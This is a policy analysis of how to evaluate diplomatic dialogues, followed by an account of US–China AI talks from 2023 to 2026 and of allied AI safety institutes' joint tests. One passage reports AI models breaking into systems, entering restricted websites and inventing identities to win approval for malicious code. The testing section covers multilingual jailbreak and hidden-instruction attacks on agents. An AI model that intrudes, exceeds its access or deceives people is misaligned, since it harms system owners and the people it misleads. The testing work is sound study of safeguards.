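Evaluators need other measures for unofficial talks, whose participants can't make promises for their governments. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) reports that Peter Jones, in a 2015 book on Track 2 diplomacy, allows participants to have government links as long as everyone understands that they speak for themselves. Such talks usually affect policy only if somebody takes an idea from the meeting to an official who can use it.

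In *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), Dalia Dassa Kaye studied unofficial security talks in the Middle East and South Asia for RAND. She asked whether participants had come to think about security more cooperatively, whether their societies had acknowledged the ideas from the talks, and whether those ideas had influenced official policy.

An evaluator can measure changed views by asking participants the same questions before and after a series of meetings. But people who agree to attend are often sympathetic already, and guests may give polite answers to their hosts. More cooperative views are also not always more accurate, since a rival may have hostile plans. A better test would be to ask American participants to predict how Chinese experts will answer certain questions, and then compare the predictions with the answers. Participants whose predictions improve have learned something, even if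 they trust the other side no more than before.

Scholars call the movement of ideas or people from unofficial talks into official ones "transfer". In *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, Esra Çuhadar (2009) compared four initiatives between Israelis and Palestinians on water and Jerusalem. Transfer can affect the outcome of negotiations or the process, for instance by teaching negotiators what worries the other side. Çuhadar found successful transfer to the outcome in only one case. In that case, the organizers had carried out their plans for passing on ideas, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political will. One success is not enough to tell which of these conditions mattered most.

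Transfer from unofficial talks to negotiations worked less well when some sides carried over more people and ideas than others. A list of attendees would not reveal this lack of reciprocity. Two delegations may learn the same amount at a meeting, but a government won't benefit if its delegation can't brief it.

Unofficial talks have sometimes had more influence. *Evaluating the Contributions of Track-Two Diplomacy to Conflict Termination in South Africa* (Lieberfeld, 2002) examines three initiatives in which white South Africans met members of the African National Congress before formal negotiations began. The meetings contributed to official decisions about whether to negotiate, both directly and through public opinion and party politics. South Africa is a favorable case, however, because the conflict ended in a settlement. Similar meetings may have taken place in conflicts that continued,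 without being studied.

More recently, the research organization Inclusive Peace (2023) tried to make transfer easier to follow, drawing on 24 interviews and three workshops about peace efforts in Yemen and Syria. Its framework covers what passes from unofficial to official talks, who receives it and how it gets there. Organizers can use the framework to plan transfer, and evaluators can use it afterwards to see what happened. The full study, *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz, 2023), has an appendix on the difficulties of tracking transfer.

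Relationships are a third possible benefit, and may help with subjects that no meeting covered. Thornton recalled that an American official wanted to discuss a marine conservation area in the Antarctic but couldn't get a meeting in Beijing. The Chinese Coast Guard turned out to have some say in the matter. Because it took part in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the Americans had contacts there, and they eventually made progress. Rorry Daniels, another of the audit's researchers, said that officials used such contacts in crises because they knew whom to call.

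These stories come from people who valued the dialogue. Relationships are also lost when officials change jobs. If a quarter of the officials on each side change jobs every year, the chance that both members of a given pair are still in their posts after two years is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. Evaluators should check whether officials can still reach the right person rather than rely on how many people met.

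### How to evaluate a dialogue

Suppose American and Chinese officials plan meetings on how to test whether AI models help people make biological weapons. The evaluation should begin before the first meeting, with a theory of change, an account of how the talks are supposed to reduce the danger. In this case, testers in one country would tell testers in the other which of their methods had missed dangerous behavior. The other country's testers would adopt better methods, developers would find and fix more flaws, and criminals would get less help from the models.

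Writing down these four steps shows how much has to go right. If each step has a 70% chance of success once the one before it has succeeded, the whole chain has only a 24% chance. An evaluator can also use the steps to decide what to check first. If nobody adopts a new test, the evaluator has no reason to credit the meetings with making models safer.

The evaluator then needs a baseline, a record of conditions before the talks. Here it would include the tests that developers in each country already use and the flaws those tests detect. The baseline should cover several dates before the talks, because conditions may already be changing. FireEye's counts of Chinese hacking, for example, had been falling for more than a year before the 2015 cyber agreement. An evaluator with only one figure from 2014 and another from 2016 could have credited the agreement with the whole decline.

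The next step is to choose indicators, which are observable signs of success or failure. One example is that, within six months, at least one developer in each country has used a test it learned about through the talks. This is a better indicator than "deeper cooperation on testing", which almost any meeting would satisfy. The evaluator should record who will check the indicator, what evidence will count and what result would mean failure. Separate indicators for each country would show whether only one side is benefiting.

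Evaluations should include indicators of harm as well as benefit. Guest and colleagues warn that AI safety talks could spread technical knowledge about building more powerful models, or lead officials to suspect participants of conducting their own foreign policy.

After the meetings, the evaluator examines whether and how the discussions influenced later decisions. If a Chinese agency adopts a new test, the evaluator would want to know who proposed it, when that person first heard of it, and whether an earlier draft already included it. In *Transfer 2.0*, Çuhadar and Paffenholz note that transfer also occurs outside Track 2 workshops. For example, the agency might have found the test in a published paper.

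When governments keep most documents secret, failing to find a memo that credits the meetings with the decision is weak evidence that a dialogue failed, but finding one is strong evidence that it worked. Suppose the evaluator starts with even odds that the meetings caused the decision, and the chance of finding such a memo is 40% if they did and 5% if they did not. Finding the memo raises the probability from 50% to 89%, while failing to find one lowers it only to 39%.

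Finally, the evaluator asks what would have happened without the dialogue. One way to find out is to order the topics at random. The two governments could agree on 12 topics and draw lots to choose six for the first year, leaving the rest for the second. After the first year, the evaluator would compare progress on the two groups. This would work only for topics that can wait, and 12 is a small sample. Suppose four of the six discussed topics led to new policies and only one of the others did. Even if the dialogue had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favor would occur about 12% of the time. The comparison would still be fairer than one in which diplomats had chosen the easiest topics to discuss first.

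### Secrecy, long delays and quiet years

Secrecy limits even a well-planned evaluation. American evaluators can interview American officials more easily than Chinese ones, so they are likely to know more about what the United States learned than about what it gave away. Both the Kaysen panel and the 2021 audit depended heavily on American accounts.

Delayed results create a different problem. According to Jasper, China's promises to strengthen its anti-monopoly rules led to a more powerful regulator only after the Strategic and Economic Dialogue had ended. An evaluation in the dialogue's last year would have missed this result. But the longer an evaluator waits, the more other causes could explain a change. Setting several review dates in advance, perhaps after six months, two years and five years, would at least keep supporters from waiting for a good result before they evaluate the dialogue.

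Preventing a crisis leaves little evidence. Suppose a serious crisis has a 5% chance of occurring each year without a dialogue and a 2.5% chance with one. The chance of ten years passing without a crisis would be 60% without the dialogue and 78% with it. After ten such years, someone who initially thought the dialogue was equally likely to work or have no effect should be only 56% confident that it worked. Exercises and minor incidents are more useful because they happen more often and let evaluators see how quickly officials respond.

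Organizers also tend to evaluate their own dialogues. They know the most about the talks, but they usually want to continue them, and their sponsors may want to hear that the money was well spent. The National Academy appointed the panel that reviewed the Academy's exchanges, although the panel did report that the Soviet side had probably learned more. A sponsor could reduce this conflict of interest by hiring an evaluator before the talks start and giving the organizers no control over that person's pay or conclusions.

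Targets can reward easy promises if officials choose what they promise. A delegation that keeps all ten of its easy promises has a higher success rate than one that keeps two of four difficult promises, even if the second delegation achieved more. Critics of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue suspected China of promising only what it already planned to do. Repetition can also inflate a total, as it would under the GAO's counting rule. Independent experts could rate the difficulty of each promise when the governments make it, before anyone knows the result.

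### Does measurement make people less candid?

Many diplomats would object that evaluating a dialogue damages it. An engineer who expects an evaluator to record every admission may admit nothing. The American commissioners on the Standing Consultative Commission thought that privacy let them ask about suspicious Soviet activity without a public dispute. Guest and colleagues likewise advise organizers of AI safety talks to keep confidential who said what, and to consider withholding some participants' names.

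The objection is strongest against public scores and transcripts. An evaluator can often avoid both by examining what governments did after a meeting rather than recording what individuals said in it. A small team with security clearance could score the agreed indicators in confidence and publish only a general conclusion. Participants would have to know these rules before the first meeting, because a later promise of confidentiality would come too late to affect how openly they spoke.

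Independent reviewers could read the files and interview participants afterward. This would protect the conversation better than having an observer in the room, but the reviewers would depend on incomplete notes and memories, and they would need access to officials who might prefer not to cooperate.

Governments can also report to legislators in private. American officials told GAO they had to avoid disclosures that would weaken the United States in continuing talks with China. GAO still favored public reporting, with confidential reports to Congress where appropriate. During the Cold War, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that considered existing exchanges with the Soviet bloc a security risk, proposed a bipartisan committee to evaluate them continuously and report to Congress.

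A legal duty to report isn't enough by itself. The Pentagon had one and was still late with its reports on Chinese military contacts. Members of Congress may also leak a confidential report or quote only the parts that suit them. A narrow report on whether each government took the agreed steps would give them less to misuse than a summary of the conversation.

Some publicity can help a dialogue. Guest and colleagues suggest that a public statement could show that experts in both countries worry about AI risks, which might make each side less afraid that the other will ignore safety. Participants can agree on such a statement without revealing who raised a concern or how anyone responded.

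## What the US–China government talks on AI have produced, 2023–2026

Since November 2023, American and Chinese presidents have discussed AI in at least five meetings. Their officials have publicly acknowledged only two sessions on it, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Most of the claimed results therefore come from summits, where leaders make announcements and leave the details to others. Some of these results exist only in a politician's remarks, some appear in official texts, and a few have led to action.

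### Woodside: an agreement to talk

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. In separate accounts of the meeting, both governments said they had agreed to hold government talks on AI, but neither named a date, an agenda or the agencies that would take part.

A few days earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported that the two presidents were ready to promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such promise at Woodside, but they took up part of the idea a year later in Lima. The agreement to talk led to a meeting, though officials took six months to arrange it.

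### Geneva: technical experts or generalists?

The two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both governments called the talks "constructive" (Xu and Yang, 2024, *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*). The White House said its officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two sides issued no joint text, and American officials had said beforehand that they weren't seeking one.

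Researchers disagree about what went wrong. Brookings blames a mismatch between the delegations. In its account, the United States sent technical experts, headed by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion then drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the same American leaders as part of a "generalist" channel. According to the paper, both delegations came from diplomatic and security offices, and neither represented an institution that had both the ability to test advanced models and authority over them.

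The two accounts differ mainly over what counts as technical expertise. The newsletter Geopolitechs reports in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* that the American side included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. Such officials can know AI policy well without being able to test a model. Brookings could fairly call them experts compared with ordinary diplomats, and the Asia Society could call them generalists compared with engineers.

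The Chinese side, too, included more than diplomats. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led it, and Geopolitechs lists four supporting agencies, including the science ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. It is unclear how much their representatives said. The choice of lead department is more revealing, because the foreign ministry has an arms-control department that deals with AI but chose the one that manages relations with Washington.

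That choice fits Geopolitechs' view that China treated the dialogue partly as a "cooperation pillar" of the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change, while the United States wanted a specialized channel for managing risks. A cordial meeting was therefore a success by China's standard, but the United States also needed it to produce some useful information about AI.

The diagnosis affects whom Washington should send to the next round. If Brookings is right, Washington should find out whom China is sending and match them, with senior officials and specialists on both sides. But if the Asia Society is right, two well-matched delegations could still have achieved little, because no delegate could have changed how either country tests its models. A full list of delegates and their jobs would help settle the question.

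### Lima and the missing second round

Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, met Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. Geopolitechs reported in *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* that China's statement on the meeting indicated there would be a second round of AI talks. That round did not take place before Biden left office.

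At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments recorded this in writing. In 2026, the Asia Society described the affirmation as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon and does not mention the systems that inform that decision. An AI program could still analyze radar data and wrongly warn a president of an incoming attack. If the president then ordered retaliation, a human would have made the decision, as the statement requires.

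Brookings argues that each side thought the policy was sensible for its own reasons and did not make its restraint depend on the other's, and that the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. The American record supports this, since the United States had made a similar commitment with Britain and France in 2022 and had then urged China to do the same. In Lima, the United States got a public statement that it had wanted for some time.

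The Asia Society attributes the end of the Geneva channel mainly to its generalist staff, and says that neither the channel nor Center's post at the State Department survived the change of president. The timing weakens this account, because the second round had still not happened when Trump took office, more than eight months after the Geneva meeting. A new administration might also have dropped a channel staffed by engineers, particularly during the 2025 trade war. The loss of Center's post probably did some damage too, because it left the State Department without an obvious person to revive the talks.

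### Beijing: one summit, two descriptions

Interest in official talks revived in April 2026, after the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown security flaws in software. Anthropic decided not to release the model publicly and refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Brookings regards the announcement as the turning point for advocates of renewed talks.

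Trump and Xi met in Beijing a few weeks later, from 13 to 15 May. Bessent spoke afterwards of the protocol on non-state actors, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account was broader. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, and that the two countries should work together to promote AI development and improve its governance.

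Bessent and Guo described different results, since a protocol sets out procedures and a dialogue need not produce any. The Asia Society noted that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit and that Washington issued no parallel statement. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu found a similar gap between the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

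The first session took place four months later. That summer, there was a rumor that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's seven-person top committee. Brookings worried that such a senior politician would give the meeting a "political tinge". In June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models, which gave American officials something to explain to their Chinese counterparts.

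On 7 September, China's foreign ministry still would not confirm a meeting. Asked about reports of talks within weeks, a spokesperson said only that the two sides were in communication on AI, Xinhua reported (Shao and Feng, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*).

### New York: AI joins the trade talks

Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of their economic consultations. China's commerce ministry disclosed the AI session four days later, in a briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry listed tariff cuts, a trade council, an investment council and the extension of an earlier trade deal, and said the two sides had reached "multiple points of consensus" on economic issues. It then mentioned the AI dialogue in one sentence and described no result.

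Bessent was a little more specific. He said the United States had proposed a mechanism for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security, Roytburg reported. Five days later the two governments announced an agreement to set up an incident channel. The trade talks had evidently brought the idea to the two presidents quickly, helped by the deadline of Xi's visit. The speed suggests that officials left most of the difficult details for later.

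On 24 September, however, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China took the same position, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control.

Roytburg took this as a sign that the administration's public position did not fully match its private diplomacy. But Trump could consistently reject new rules for American companies and accept an incident channel, since a duty to warn the other government doesn't limit what anyone may build. The remarks are better evidence that the dialogue is unlikely to produce any agreed restriction on AI development soon.

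### Washington: two texts of one agreement

The White House published its account of Xi's visit late on 25 September, and China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own the next day. Each account has only three sentences on AI. The table compares the wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
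| **Stage reached** | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Incident channel** | Agreed to establish it | Agreed to establish it |

The passages are so similar that officials almost certainly negotiated them together. The September agreement is therefore better documented than the one in May, when only China presented the dialogue as a formal result.

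The difference in dates could matter to an evaluator, because an exchange in late October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one. The governments' accounts also differ on terminology. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese passage refers to AI throughout, and the foreign ministry was still using that term two days later.

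Of the three commitments, only the next exchange had a date, although the incident channel was more consequential. In these passages, the governments also did not define an incident, name the agencies in charge or list any topics for discussion. The trade commitments that the GAO reviewed also often lacked deadlines.

Both governments accepted the same obligation under the incident channel, in almost the same words, but they might not use it equally. In 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, another entered restricted parts of an Australian government website, and an Anthropic model invented identities to persuade people to approve malicious code during a British security test. If these cases, all involving American models, are typical, the United States would at first have more to report than China. But American companies may disclose more of their failures, in which case China might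 have just as much to report and be less used to reporting it.

The two governments may also mean different things by "reciprocity". In the official English translation, both want a relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. In the Chinese version, quoted in Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识 同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道* (2026), the word for "reciprocity" is *duideng*, which also conveys equal standing. An American official who asks for "reciprocity" could want information of equal value, while a Chinese official who asks for *duideng* might want equal rank and treatment, which is closer to symmetry.

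The two governments also disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and described the talks with Washington as one path towards "AI for good and for all". Officials could still compare tests or send warnings despite this disagreement, but it would become a problem if China proposed taking a result to the UN, or if the United States refused to put results in writing for fear that others would treat them as international rules.

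Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the agreement's emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable, according to ABC News. Yet the presidents extended their trade truce by only two months at the same summit, so the officials responsible for the AI dialogue would soon have to deal with tariffs again.

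### Bessent's agenda for November

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York nonprofit. He expected the two sides to discuss testing methods, incident alerts and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries, The Straits Times reported.

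It is less certain that China accepted this agenda. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not list testing or human authority as areas of work. Chinese officials may have agreed to them in private, but on the public evidence, pre-release testing is an American expectation, whereas both governments have committed to the incident channel.

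By 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange. EconoTimes found nothing in public statements about who would staff the incident channel or what either government should do after receiving an alert. Bessent had said the two countries were still establishing the channel, so it was probably not yet working when he spoke.

### Shenzhen: a spoken agreement

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account repeated Xi's line that AI should always remain under human control.

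Bessent announced the most specific result in a television interview the next day, but AsiaOne quotes him describing it in two different ways. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version would be a large change. Some warships have guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. If such a gun used AI, a rule covering "any" military decision would require a person to approve each shot. The second version would allow the gun to keep firing by itself. It probably wouldn't change much, since no government is known to let a computer start a major operation. It also leaves open how much the human must do, so a general would count as "involved" even if he approved a thousand computer-selected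 targets in an hour, which is too many to examine individually.

Even the second version would go further than the Lima statement, because it covers conventional as well as nuclear operations. But it is much less well documented. Both governments put the Lima statement in writing, whereas Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the Shenzhen agreement. China's general call for human control is compatible with what Bessent said but does not confirm it. Without a text, a Chinese or American officer could not know which version to follow.

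On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. The presidents still discussed AI. This is only weak evidence that the dialogue can survive such disputes, because China was hosting the APEC summit and had strong reasons to avoid a public breakdown.

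### Did the November exchange take place?

As of 5 December 2026, public reporting does not show whether officials held the exchange both governments had scheduled for November, or who attended. It is also unclear whether the incident channel works.

Part of the difficulty is that the governments never explained what would count as an "exchange". Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the presidents did talk about AI there, so either government could claim that the summit met the deadline. That would be a generous reading, because a few minutes of conversation between presidents would not let testers compare methods. In September, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also referred to the November event as the "next round" of the dialogue, which suggests a meeting of officials like the one in New York.

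The lack of news is only weak evidence that officials did not meet. A successful AI meeting would have given both governments something to advertise, and China promptly publicized the maritime safety talks it hosted in Shanghai the week of the Shenzhen summit. But Beijing would not confirm the New York session in advance and disclosed it four days late, in a briefing about trade.

The incident channel is harder to judge from outside, because a working channel might carry no messages for months. Officials could remove much of the doubt by announcing that each side had named its contacts and answered a test message, without publishing the contacts' names or anything about a real incident. The next natural occasion for such an announcement is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

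The table lists the main results that officials have claimed since 2023, with their status on 5 December 2026.

| Claimed result | Documentary basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI (Woodside, 2023) | Separate statements by both governments | Done once, in Geneva in May 2024 |
| Second round of talks (Beijing, August 2024) | Chinese statement on the Wang–Sullivan meeting | Not held before Biden left office |
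| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lima, 2024) | Statements by both governments | Declared; effect on military practice unknown |
| New intergovernmental dialogue (Beijing, May 2026) | Chinese foreign ministry statement; remarks by Bessent | First session held in New York in September 2026 |
| Protocol to keep models from non-state actors (Beijing, May 2026) | Remarks by Bessent | Absent from the September passages on AI |
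| 2026 AI Dialogue, with an exchange in November (Washington, September 2026) | Matching texts from the White House and State Council | Created on paper; unclear whether the November exchange took place |
| Incident channel (Washington, September 2026) | Matching texts from the White House and State Council | Agreed; unclear whether it works |
| Exchange of methods for testing models (November 2026) | Speech by Bessent | Expected by Washington; not in China's public summary |
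| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Television interview with Bessent | Spoken claim in two versions; no written text released after the talks |

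## What US-convened AI talks with allies and larger groups have produced

Distrust and mismatched delegations have hampered US talks with China on AI. Both problems were much smaller when the United States convened testing institutes from friendly governments in November 2024, so the institutes' record gives some idea of what an AI dialogue can achieve in good conditions. Talks on military AI offer another comparison because they involved dozens of countries, at times including China.

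### A network of testing institutes

The Commerce and State departments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became the first chair. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) calls them "technical organisations" and lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on matters such as interpreting test results, and helping more countries take part. Each includes the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member had to share anything in particular.

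The launch also came with more than $11 million in pledges for research on AI-generated content, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* from NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. Only three of the ten members pledged government money: the United States ($3.8 million), South Korea ($1.8 million a year for four years) and Australia (about $1.4 million a year). The US money was to come through the foreign-aid agency USAID, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025.

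In December 2025 CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, where they confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the United Kingdom as coordinator. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST said CAISI took part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

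The network therefore outlasted the change of president, while the Geneva channel with China did not. One likely reason is that the network's other nine members could carry on while the US reconsidered its role, whereas a dialogue between two governments stops when either one loses interest.

### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint tests of AI models. Their main purpose was to improve testing methods, and the reports warn against treating the scores as verdicts on the models.

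| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | October–November 2024 | Presented in February 2025 | 2025; full report in 2026 |
| **Leaders** | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| **Models** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Unnamed |
| **Tasks** | School mathematics, reading, academic knowledge in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking |
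| **American role** | Joint leader | Helped to analyze the hacking results | None as a participant |

In the first test, three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems. It scored 96.4% in the American run, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's. According to the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams then compared their code and the model's answers, and found that their software extracted answers differently and allowed answers of different lengths. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

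Reading scores also differed, but this time because the teams instructed the model differently. The model scored 82.7 for the American team, which spent more time refining its instructions, and 73.3 for the British team, which used basic ones. Neither team made a mistake, but a government that received only one of these scores could get a misleading idea of what the model could do.

For the second test, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Human graders and an AI model used as a judge disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Often the tested model had given a warning and then harmful help, which the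 AI judge missed.

The hacking part of the second test used Mistral Large. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says the United Kingdom ran 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each, along with 40 longer tasks in English and Korean.

The third test covered agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. An agent passed if, for example, it refused to commit fraud or ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that one agent passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%. These low pass rates overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't work a tool. With only 156 tasks per language, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about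 eight percentage points either way.

Local expertise helped explain some of the results. Canada's team noticed that agents sometimes resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at following Farsi instructions of any kind. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable, which readers would not have inferred from the scores alone.

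The clearest outcome of these tests is that the institutes changed their own methods. After the scoring problems of 2024, they agreed on instructions and software for the hacking tests before the second exercise, which saved time later. In the third exercise, they used two AI judges instead of one and kept the judges' verdicts off the human graders' main worksheets.

### Who did the work

Members did not contribute equally. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the role of all ten members in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya helped grade answers and later wrote ten fraud tasks for the third test, but there is no record that it ran a model. Adan and colleagues distinguish supplying tasks or languages from deciding what counts as harm and how to score it. Kenya's staff received credit as co-authors, but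 that doesn't show whether Kenya could repeat the test by itself.

This arrangement is close to diffuse reciprocity. Singapore did much of the computing and received translations and judgments from native speakers in return, and nobody had to decide how much translation equaled a given amount of computing. Some members may still end up dependent on others, so Adan and colleagues want access to come with control over methods and publication.

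The American contribution shrank from one test to the next. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that US withdrawal from joint testing has made the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". That fits the testing record, since Adan and colleagues still counted only three published exercises in November 2026. But it leaves out other American work. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and the third exercise, which the United States did not join, used a version of a hacking benchmark that CAISI had built and posted online.

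### A guide after twenty months

The network's most usable product is a guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which members completed around their July meeting in Seoul. It builds on draft guidance from NIST and explains how to choose a test, bring out a model's full ability, and check for errors.

The guide covers mainly existing tests that software can grade. It leaves out tests of agents, deliberate attacks on safeguards, and studies of whether AI helps people do harm. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, even though the 2024 mission statement listed that as a shared task. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute said members would next focus particularly on agents.

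Even these friendly governments have not agreed on what to tell each other. The institute's earlier *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed information sharing as an open question, because details of a test can help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. Canada's institute has since proposed being open about purposes and methods but withholding material such as data on biological weapons and techniques for defeating safeguards.

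The participants described the limits of their tests frankly, and Adan and colleagues examined the division of labor. Neither kind of study shows whether the network made any AI model safer. A small evaluation of the guide would be easy to arrange, with several evaluators who had never worked together testing one model, half with the guide and half without it. If the guide works, scores should vary less among those who used it.

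### The Political Declaration on military AI

The State Department proposed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which isn't legally binding, in February 2023. Endorsing states accept ten measures, and the 315th Airlift Wing of the US Air Force Reserve summarizes several of them. Armed forces should define what each AI system is for, make it possible to audit, test it throughout its life and be able to detect unintended behavior. Senior officials should review the uses with the most serious consequences.

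Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, according to the Lieber Institute's piece of the same name. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, not including China. Endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and formed working groups on assurance (whether systems work as intended), accountability and oversight. UN Web TV's page of the same name, for a later event at the United Nations, mentions expert exchanges, shared practices and training.

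These are outputs, and public sources don't show what the working groups concluded or whether any army changed its procedures. The declaration calls for states to release appropriate information about how they carry out the measures but sets no deadline or common format. A government that already tested its weapons thoroughly could sign without doing anything new.

The obligations are the same for every country, but one with hundreds of military AI systems has far more to test and review than one with none. Each counts as one endorsement, so a better metric would be how many states have published a testing policy that covers all ten measures.

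The declaration's standing under the Trump administration is unclear. Public reporting shows neither a formal withdrawal nor new results from the working groups.

### Washington and Beijing at the military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each ended with a non-binding document. The figures in the table come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute.

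| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 40 of the 85 attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Only 35 states signed the joint declaration on military AI in A Coruña, and a few more joined in the following weeks. Several close US allies, including Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed even though the United States did not, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI*. Delegates quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) said that tensions between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate.

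Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported that China's delegation spoke in favor of openness, inclusiveness and practical cooperation but declined to sign. A Beijing Daily reporter attributed the American refusal to strategic calculations.

A government's refusal to support a text is weak evidence that it rejects the ideas in it. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. Yet a year earlier in Lima, the United States and China had both affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two rivals may accept a sentence they wrote themselves more readily than a longer document that dozens of countries might later cite against them.

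Endorsements, including China's in 2023, are equally weak evidence of restraint. The A Coruña document also left out the permanent dialogue that an independent commission had recommended, which could have been used to follow up on such promises.

### What carries over to talks with a rival

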